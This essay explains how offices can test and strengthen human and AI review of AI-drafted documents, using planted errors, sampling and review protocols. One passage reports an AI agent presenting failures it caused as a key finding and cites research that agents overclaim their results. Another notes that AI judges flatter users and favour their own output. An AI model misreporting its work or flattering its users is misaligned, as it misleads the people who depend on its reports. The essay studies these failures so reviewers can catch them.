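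Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group, compared with 76% of the control group). Rejection was the right answer, but because all three papers were bad, the trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or just made them harsher. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten studies, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

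All these detection rates could be too low, since nobody asked the reviewers for a complete list and they may have noticed flaws without reporting them. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers also found the published originals of the papers. A few took publication as a sign that the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had altered the paper and searched harder. An office can prevent reviewers from finding the originals by planting errors in drafts it has never released.

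### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Airports routinely test security officers with planted errors. As officers look at X-ray images of bags, a system called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or another prohibited item to the image of a real bag. The software records whether the officer flags the item, then immediately identifies it as a test. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport screening, and they quote a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

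The system exists partly because real threats are rare, and people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. In baggage screening, researchers attribute this to officers flagging bags less readily, rather than losing the ability to see threats. The projected pictures make threats appear more often and give officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

A reviewer of AI drafts may face the same problem as the drafts improve. If her d′ stays at 1.34 and she flags 5.6% of sound statements, she will find 40% of the errors. If months of nearly clean drafts lead her to flag only 1% of sound statements, she will find about 16% of the errors, even though she can still tell errors from sound work as well as before. These figures are invented, and reading an argument differs from searching an image, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

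Planting errors regularly might keep her alert, but a test with many errors, or one that everybody expects, may produce a higher detection rate than she achieves in an ordinary week. This is another reason to plant few errors in each draft and spread the tests over the year.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend combining data from many projected images before judging an airport security officer, and drawing the images from a large collection that represents the real threats. Scores also depend on how difficult the item is, its angle and how cluttered the bag is. Similarly, an approver who happened to get three subtle errors would look worse than a colleague who got three blatant ones.

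The planted items also have to resemble real ones. In their *Test and Evaluation Plan* for the US aviation authority, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) proposed checking this by comparing how well officers detected fictional and real threats. An office could do the same by using test copies that contain both newly written errors and errors from past drafts that were found only after sign-off. If reviewers find far more of the new errors, the new ones are too easy.

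Planted errors can also show when a reviewer's attention fades. According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules limit officers to 20 minutes of screening at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. If the organiser spreads errors of similar difficulty through the sixty pages, the office can see whether the deputy director finds fewer towards the end of her ninety minutes.

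### Testing AI reviewers

AI reviewers are convenient to test this way because a researcher can run dozens of them on the same altered papers within days. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30.

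Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems that missed different errors. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about its advance registration and about having reported every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several measures and reported only the one that worked.

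Litvak did not measure false positives, so the scores are hard to use on their own. The best system produced 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and most of them didn't concern a planted error. Some of those may have identified genuine problems in the original papers. If the deputy director needed five minutes to check each comment, 51 would take her more than four hours. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking together produced about 3,600 comments, no doubt with many duplicates, so catching 93 errors could require a lot of sorting. An AI model also matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the results.

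The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false positives. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve reviewers. One of the reviewers was their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which retrieves cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. Some models received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others detailed instructions.

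| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Claude Code, a coding agent, had the same model and tools with and without the detailed instructions, so its improvement of more than 30 percentage points came from the instructions alone. In the astrophysics test, it wrote and ran programs to check numbers only when it had those instructions. It never fetched the cited papers, though it could have. SKEPTHICAL has to fetch them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 26.7% for any other system. Having to fetch the papers gave no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because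 the models already knew that literature better.

To measure false positives, Zubeldia and colleagues gave each reviewer clean copies of the same papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Calculating d′ would require the share of sound statements that were wrongly flagged, which this figure doesn't give. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. AI models made many of the judgements about which flags were false, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper.

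Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues relied more on people. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and a checker built on GPT-5 found 60% of them. They then ran the checker on published papers, examined 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). An office could sensibly do the same, using planted errors to measure how many errors are caught and unaltered documents to measure how many flags are false.

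Alharbi's results were much worse. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate, so the instruction may have made the models flag more passages in general, including correct ones.

The *BMJ* reviewers faced different papers and errors from those the AI reviewers faced, and most were writing an ordinary review, so the headline figures don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good as people. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so an office that plans to use an AI reviewer should test the current version on its own kind of document.

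### What a score of 8 out of 20 means

If the deputy director reviews five test drafts and finds 8 of the 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. This result shows that she misses many errors, but not whether she typically finds a quarter of them or more than half.

She also finds six real errors that nobody had planted. If she finds real errors at the same rate as planted ones, those six are 40% of the total:

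6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 real errors, of which nine remain

Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 40% gives about 10 to 27 real errors. The true uncertainty is wider, because chance also affects how many real errors she found.

The calculation depends heavily on planted and real errors being equally hard to find. If the 6 real errors the reviewer found are only 20% of the total, there are 30, and 24 remain. One remedy is to calculate separately for each type of error, such as wrong figures or overstated sources. Litvak suggests a similar correction for AI reviewers. If they catch only 10% of one type of error, the true number is about ten times what they report. The correction doesn't work for a type they never catch, because it would mean dividing by zero.

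The same method can roughly estimate how many mistakes published AI research contains. The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83% of those are real and the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5. Both percentages come from small samples, and the 83% comes only from papers where the checker had flagged something potentially serious.

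An office can also estimate the total without planting anything, by having two people review the same draft separately. Suppose the deputy director finds 12 real errors and a colleague finds 10, with six in common. She found six of the colleague's ten, which suggests that she finds 60% of all the errors. Her 12 would then be 60% of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 errors

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

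This works only if one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find. A draft might have 10 obvious errors, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer would find 10 errors, and they would have between six and seven in common. The formula would then give a total of about 15, half the true number. The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers talk to each other, and too high if they concentrate on different pages.

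### Comparing two protocols

To find out whether a new checklist works, the office has to compare two detection rates, which takes far more errors than most people expect. Suppose reviewers find 40% of errors with the present form, and a better one would raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 97 independent errors in each condition:

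n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success, and 0.5 is the average of the two detection rates. Halving the expected improvement would roughly quadruple the number of errors needed.

Careful reviewers tend to find more errors than careless ones, so one reviewer's results on different errors are not independent. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.1 and each reviewer gets ten errors, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs about 185 errors per condition, which takes 19 reviewers instead of the ten that would be enough if the results were independent. Giving each reviewer 20 errors lowers the number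 of reviewers only to 15, so recruiting more people usually helps more than lengthening the test.

These numbers can be smaller if each reviewer checks one draft with the new list and another without it, because this removes differences between reviewers from the comparison. The organiser should vary which draft comes with the list, in case one draft's errors are easier to find. The order of the two reviews is harder to deal with, since a reviewer who uses the list first may remember its questions when working without it.

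An office with three approvers can't run a trial of this size alone, but several departments could pool results if they used the same drafts, key and scoring rules. A smaller test is still worth running to look for large gaps. If all three approvers miss the deleted warning about displaced patients, the office can decide without a significance test that someone should start checking for omitted downsides.

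## Checking an AI-drafted document

Most review forms were designed when people wrote the drafts, and they check for mistakes people make, such as miscopying a figure or forgetting an annex. These mistakes often come with visible signs of haste, so an approver who finds two typing errors on the first page has reason to read the rest more closely. AI systems can make the same mistakes, but an AI draft can also be wrong even when it passes every item on the form.

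| Item on the form | Mistake it was written for | What can still be wrong with an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Figures verified" | A copying slip or a wrong total | The figure matches the source but measures something else |
| "Sources cited" | A claim without a reference | The source exists but doesn't support the claim |
| "Summary agrees with text" | A summary left over from an earlier version | Text and summary both turn a finding about one city into a general rule |
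| "All sections complete" | A missing section | Every section is there, but an awkward fact isn't |
| "Proofread" | Typing errors and clumsy sentences | The text reads well whether or not anybody has checked it |

The last row matters because approvers have long used polish as a rough sign of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst carefully checks half of an office's drafts. When people wrote the drafts, 80% of the checked ones and 20% of the others had a faultless first page, so a draft with a faultless first page had an 80% chance of having been checked. If an AI system now gives 99% of drafts a faultless first page, whether or not the analyst checked them, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before the approver opened the document. Polish stops being a useful sign of care whenever careless drafts look as good as careful ones.

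### Errors that reached the public

Western Australia paid the consultancy Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, Deloitte disclosed in the document that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. In October 2026 critics, first on Reddit, pointed out references to sources that don't exist. Deloitte called these minor errors. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. The government is seeking a refund, although it says it has been told the errors don't change the modelling or the findings.

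An ordinary "totals checked" item would have caught the missing A$260 million if the reviewer had actually checked the totals. It isn't clear whether AI contributed to that mistake, but the mistake shows that the old checklist items are still useful.

A Deloitte report on the shortage of nurses and doctors in a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. A reviewer who looked up only the names would have found real experts and missed that the studies were fake.

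Government departments have made similar mistakes without consultants. In September 2026 a US judge blocked new rules from the Department of Health and Human Services that cut tens of millions of dollars from local grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* that the judge found the rules relied on nonexistent studies, apparently generated by AI. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the department also wilfully misinterpreted other studies. If so, people were to blame for the misreading, and a better AI system would not have prevented it.

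Invented references are the most common error in these cases, partly because they are easy to detect: anyone can search for a title and find nothing. Showing that a real study doesn't support a sentence requires reading the study, and showing that a report left something out requires knowing the subject. These cases therefore don't reliably show which errors are most common in AI-drafted documents overall.

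### What newer models get wrong

Invented references are also becoming rarer. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely make up citations, though some still do.

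That was one of 50 published findings about language models that they retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The expired findings mostly concerned plain failures such as miscounting letters. Errors on specialised subjects had become less common but still occurred, which matters to a department that works mostly on specialised subjects.

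Two of the three findings that grew stronger are reasons to be wary of asking an AI system for a second opinion. Models used as judges favour their own output, and they adjust their praise to match the user's stated preference. If the deputy director tells a chatbot that she likes a draft before asking for its assessment, it may just repeat her opinion.

Mollick (2026) likewise writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. The research group Epoch AI has tried to find them by giving models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude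 Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The number was right, so a reviewer who compared the text with the data would have found no discrepancy. Only someone who asked why so many runs had failed would have noticed the mistake.

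*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a technique of their own. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", so an approver should be especially wary of a draft's statements about how well its own analysis worked.

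These tasks come from one research group and may not resemble a ministerial paper. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The deputy director should expect fewer faults in a table than in the paragraph that explains it.

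Omissions in an AI draft can be hard to see. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study, presented in July 2026, of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at an American health system whose online portal drafts replies with AI. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft contained no false sentence, and a reviewer without medical training could easily have approved it.

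The researchers judged AI drafts by comparing them with what clinicians wrote, which assumes that the clinicians' replies were better. They also didn't measure how long editing took. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft is worth having only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it. An approver who is rewriting most of a page should probably send the draft back.

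### Warnings that don't tell people where to look

Many offices respond to these risks with a line on the form saying that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with false AI answers and finds that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who didn't. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements.

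Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so they can't show at which step a warning failed.

Telling reviewers where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising than giving them a general warning. In one set of experiments covering three kinds of task, people who read such a description were better at spotting the system's errors and at deciding when to rely on it. The evidence is limited, but an office can apply the idea with little effort. For example, it might replace "AI can make mistakes" on its review form with "Of the last 40 AI drafts, nine overstated what a survey had found."

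### Following wrong advice

People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference material. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

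| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with altered advice was probably larger. If the doctors did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted difference on the altered ones would be about 28 points.

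The score covered more than the final answer. Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), which appears to be the advance registration of the same trial, describes awarding points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that support or oppose each one, and for sensible next steps. Three doctors marked the responses without knowing which group each participant was in.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that flawed advice caused automation bias. But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap between the groups could arise because the control group was given the right answer, while the others had to find it themselves. The trial does show that these doctors failed to make up for the errors, despite their training and access to other references. It used an older model, and it can't show whether a checklist would have helped because it did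 not test any review protocol.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The people who were misled least tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit text after pasting it, while those who were misled most tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole sections. Some participants hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it.

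Asking an AI system whether its own sentence is true is a weak check. The rest of the finding is a correlation, and careful people may both read the instructions and notice errors, without one causing the other.

### Overruling advice that is right

An approver can also introduce errors by changing claims that were correct. Suppose a draft has 200 claims, ten of which are wrong, and she doubts six of the wrong claims and 19 of the correct ones. If she rewrites all 25 from memory, she fixes at most six errors and may introduce up to 19. This tradeoff gets worse as the AI system improves, because its drafts contain fewer errors to fix and more correct claims to spoil.

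A correction should need the same evidence as the original claim. If the deputy director remembers a different figure, she should look it up or ask the analyst to, and the form should record the source of the change. People tend to leave this out because a reviewer's edits usually aren't reviewed.

### Questions about assumptions

A forcing question is one a reviewer must answer before accepting a piece of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds on 214 people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Participants completed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task they saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o produced, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft.

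The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, usually by selecting from multiple-choice options. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers judged whether it correctly identified the error or the absence of one.

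People who answered questions about assumptions were significantly more accurate than those who answered "what if" questions, and less likely to accept a faulty draft. Answering both kinds was not significantly better than answering either one. The assumptions group also did better than people who were asked no questions, which is the comparison that matters most to an office. But after correction for the number of comparisons, that difference was not significant for overall accuracy, for accepting faulty drafts or for rejecting sound ones.

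Even the significant results look firmer than they are, because the reported effect sizes imply that the tests treated each person's answers as independent.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers and for differences between people and tasks. In that model, the odds of an accurate answer were 55% lower with the questions about assumptions than with no questions, which, taken at face value, means the questions made answers less accurate.

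A coding mistake might explain this. The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It also shows people doing better on drafts with errors, when the raw results show them doing worse, and it shows open-minded thinkers being less accurate than others. All of this would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate answers rather than accurate ones, and its results would then favour asking the questions over asking nothing. But this is an inference, and the paper doesn't mention the possibility. Until this is resolved, the study gives a reason to prefer questions about assumptions to "what if" questions, but not much reason to expect either to beat an unprompted review.

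### An hour for forty pages

The deputy director has an hour to review next month's paper on water prices, which has 40 pages and 200 sourced claims. Reading all of it would take slightly longer, so she has to choose what to read. The following protocol combines the ideas above with some from earlier sections.

| Step | Her time | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Note what the paper should contain, then compare | 15 minutes | Inferred |
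| Compare 20 randomly chosen claims with their sources | 25 minutes | Inferred |
| Test the assumptions that carry the conclusion | 10 minutes | Tested, with unclear results |
| Ask the responsible official to explain the paper | 10 minutes | Untested |

Nobody has tested the combination. An office could do so with planted errors before relying on it.

**Expected content.** Before opening the draft, she spends five minutes listing what a good paper on water prices must cover. Her list might include the effect on poor households, what happened after the last price rise and what it would cost to leave prices alone. She then reads the summary and recommendation and searches the rest for each point. She writes the list first because, once she has read forty fluent pages, the draft's headings may seem to cover everything that matters.

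The evidence for this step is indirect. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the people who were misled least began by reading the task carefully. In Litvak's test, the errors that every AI reviewer missed were omissions, so software may not find them for her. Her list covers only what she can think of in five minutes, and a colleague who knows the subject could write a better one.

**A random sample.** After the last edit, a colleague numbers the 200 claims and has a computer pick 20. He opens the source for each of the 20 and copies the relevant passage, with enough surrounding text to show where and when the finding applies. This takes him about five minutes per claim, or an hour and forty minutes in all. The deputy director then has 75 seconds to compare each claim with its passage.

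The reviewer checks whether the source supports the claim as well as whether the number matches. For example, the draft might state that higher prices cut household water use by 8%, while the source found an 8% fall in one city during a drought. The reference is real and the figure is right, but the study doesn't support the general claim.

The colleague should copy from a study's results as well as its summary, because people overstate findings too. According to the abstract of the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, users found the "what if" questions more helpful, but in the results, the difference between those and the questions about assumptions was not significant. Someone who checked that claim against the abstract alone would have approved it.

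If 5% of the claims are unsupported, there are ten among the 200. The chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them is:

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

She therefore has a 66% chance of seeing at least one. Raising this to 95% takes 51 checks, which would use her whole hour and more than four hours of her colleague's time.

| Unsupported claims among 200 | Chance that 20 checks include one | Chance that 51 checks include one |
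|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 19% | 45% |
| 10 (5%) | 66% | 95% |
| 20 (10%) | 89% | over 99% |

These figures assume that she recognises every unsupported claim when she sees it next to its source. If she recognises only 60% of them, her chance of catching at least one of the ten with 20 checks falls from 66% to about 47%. The arithmetic is exact, but this step counts as inferred because none of the studies above measured how well officials judge whether a passage supports a sentence.

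A clean sample is modest reassurance, because about one sample in 20 would be clean even if 26 of the 200 claims were unsupported. If she finds an unsupported claim, she should return the draft and have the analyst check the 180 claims she didn't sample, not just correct the one. In Western Australia, the wrong totals were discovered only after critics had found the invented references.

**Assumptions behind the recommendation.** The claim on which the recommendation depends has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so the deputy director looks for it deliberately, using a short version of the intelligence analysts' key assumptions check. If the paper recommends a 15% price rise to save water, its assumptions include that households have meters that let them see how much they use, and that they will respond to prices as people did in the cited study. She then finds the draft's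 evidence for each assumption and opens the source for the weakest.

Of these steps, only the questions about assumptions have been tested in a trial, and the results were unclear. The participants also had an easier job than she does, because they chose from ready-made assumptions about a writing plan, while she has to come up with her own about water. She then opens a source, which the trial didn't require.

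**An explanation from the responsible official.** In the last ten minutes, she asks the official responsible for the paper to explain it without notes or an AI system. She asks him why the figure is 15% and not 5%, which study matters most and whom it covered, and what finding would have led to a different recommendation. An official who can't answer has probably passed on text he doesn't understand. She should not sign until he does, even if the draft reads well.

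This step also makes clear who is responsible. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers who filed documents with AI-invented citations, and treated this as a failure of professional checking, not an excusable fault in a tool.

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which one author explains the work. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The rule is an experiment, and there is no evidence yet on whether the videos help reviewers find errors.

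In a conversation, unlike in a video, the deputy director can ask a question that the official hasn't prepared for. But the official could rehearse with a chatbot the evening before, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations from AI systems made people rely more on the systems' answers, whether right or wrong. The deputy director should therefore use what the official tells her to decide which source to open next, not as a substitute for the source.

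## Recognising a review that only produces records

An office could adopt every step of the water-prices protocol and find a year later that the only effect was longer forms. The deputy director's twelve-box form may already produce nothing but records. Suppose nobody in the department can remember it ever stopping a document. Nobody has proposed dropping it either, for sensible reasons.

### Why an empty form survives

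A review form that catches no errors can still be useful to the people who keep it. When government auditors ask how a department controls the quality of AI-drafted papers, a manager can produce 400 completed forms. If a paper turns out to be wrong, the deputy director can show that she followed the procedure, and the department can tell the press that every document gets a twelve-point review. Records that people keep mainly to protect themselves are called defensive documentation. Fraud questionnaires can likewise protect an audit firm facing a lawsuit.

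Proposing to drop the form is riskier for the person who suggests it than keeping it, because if an error gets through the following month, people will ask who removed the safeguard. Adding an item carries little risk, and few people ask for proof that it will help. A researcher quoted in *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, on the news page of the software vendor myosh, says that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity.

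In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, funders and professions expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Because following such a procedure exactly can interfere with the work, the organisation keeps it on paper while staff do the job as they think best, and everyone avoids inspecting the gap too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

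In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out that staff can also follow a procedure faithfully without achieving its purpose. They called this means-ends decoupling, to distinguish it from the policy-practice decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. In the Copenhagen theatre, nurses ticked items that nobody had said aloud, which is policy-practice decoupling. The professional developers who inspected software with a checklist found fewer errors than those without one, which is closer to means-ends decoupling.

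If the deputy director ticks "figures verified" without opening a source, an audit of the computer logs can expose it. But if she opens six sources for every paper and the serious errors are all in the assumptions, she will still pass that audit. Bromley and Powell expected this second problem, means-ends decoupling, to spread as outside scrutiny grows, because outsiders can more easily check whether an organisation did what it promised than whether doing so worked.

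Auditors are also tempted to check what is easy to check. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described how auditing spread through British public life. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, which encourages the organisation to produce records for them to examine. The audit then reassures outsiders, who learn little from it about the work. An auditor who confirms that all 400 forms exist and are signed has checked the paperwork, but the minister may take the result as assurance about the department's analysis.

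Managers can reassure themselves in the same way. Clark's *Organisational culture* summarises advice to hospital boards from Mary Dixon-Woods and Graham Martin, who warn against taking comfort in favourable compliance data instead of looking for problems. However, Power's account interprets a broad trend and doesn't show how many audits are empty.

### Procedures that add no safety

Safety researchers have looked for such procedures on construction sites and in other workplaces. Rae and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) lists some of their examples, including duplicated activities and completed forms that nobody reads.

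Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in the construction industry. One said that instructions for safe work had grown to 60 to 90 pages, so long that companies knew nobody was reading them. The companies added a short card covering the same hazards but kept the long document. Another interviewee's company had begun tracking its vehicles live but still required drivers to complete a journey form.

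A larger study combined focus groups of 29 safety professionals with about 200 hours of observation at 11 construction sites. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), one participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could begin. A supervisor said one crew heard the same hazard information at three meetings in a day. The researchers concluded that whether an activity is clutter usually depends on how people carry it out, so a briefing that wastes time at one company may protect workers at another.

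Much of this evidence is people's opinions about which procedures are useless. A worker who spends time on a form can't see an accident that it prevented. The larger study didn't establish that clutter causes injuries, and Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter.

Airlines deliberately have two pilots check the same lever, which adds protection as long as both of them look. In *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to a podcast episode, Rae argues that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. That argument needs to be applied with caution, because the duplication may be intentional and useful.

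### What safety audits correct

In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make, to see whether safety audits lead to physical improvements. Notes from The Safety of Work, a podcast Rae co-hosts, describe a weak connection between the audits and physical safety. For instance, an auditor might ask a company to update its register of ladders but not to repair any ladders. Asked whether audits improve safety, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

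Counting corrective actions can't show which hazards the auditors missed. If a site's ladders were sound and its register was out of date, correcting the register was the right response. To measure missed hazards, someone would have to inspect the same sites independently, much as an office plants errors to learn what its reviewers miss.

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) also analysed 44 reports on major accidents, collecting investigators' statements about what an audit could have done but didn't. They identified nine kinds of failure. Some audits concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, and some "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance. A silent failure can be worse than having no audit, because it gives managers a reason to stop looking for threats.

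These reports can't show how often audits fail, because audits that prevented an accident don't appear in them. Investigators who know the outcome can also easily overestimate what an auditor should have noticed.

### Why analysts use the techniques

A 2004 law required American intelligence analysts to use structured analytic techniques. For the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. One in three reported never using the techniques, despite the legal requirement.

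Analysts with more training in analysis were more likely to use the techniques (Cramér's V of 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but that association was weaker (0.23) and only just significant. Coulthart found no significant association with time pressure, but a survey of 80 people could miss a modest one.

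Analysts who used the techniques therefore seem to have done so partly because they believed in them, not only to satisfy the law. But the survey can't establish causes, because people may come to value a method after using it, and agencies may train the people most likely to need it.

Even sincere use of structured techniques doesn't guarantee better analysis. Coulthart's review of research found moderate to strong evidence for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, but later trials with analysts found no gain in accuracy. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* proposed comparing use of the techniques with the quality of the finished reports, and testing the techniques in controlled experiments. In its small sample, reports that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, although the logic behind the techniques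 wasn't always clear. An agency that only counts the reports containing a matrix would learn nothing about their accuracy or breadth.

### What records are good for

A review form can be worth keeping even if it rarely catches an error. When someone later finds an error, a record of who checked which page on which date helps an inquiry find out how it got through. Even a false tick helps, because it shows that the review failed at a step somebody claimed to have done.

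With a signature, the minister also knows whom to ask. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) makes a responsible human signatory a rule of its design, and leaves whether a check improves the signatory's judgement to be tested by experiment. An office can likewise want a named approver for accountability without assuming that this improves the analysis.

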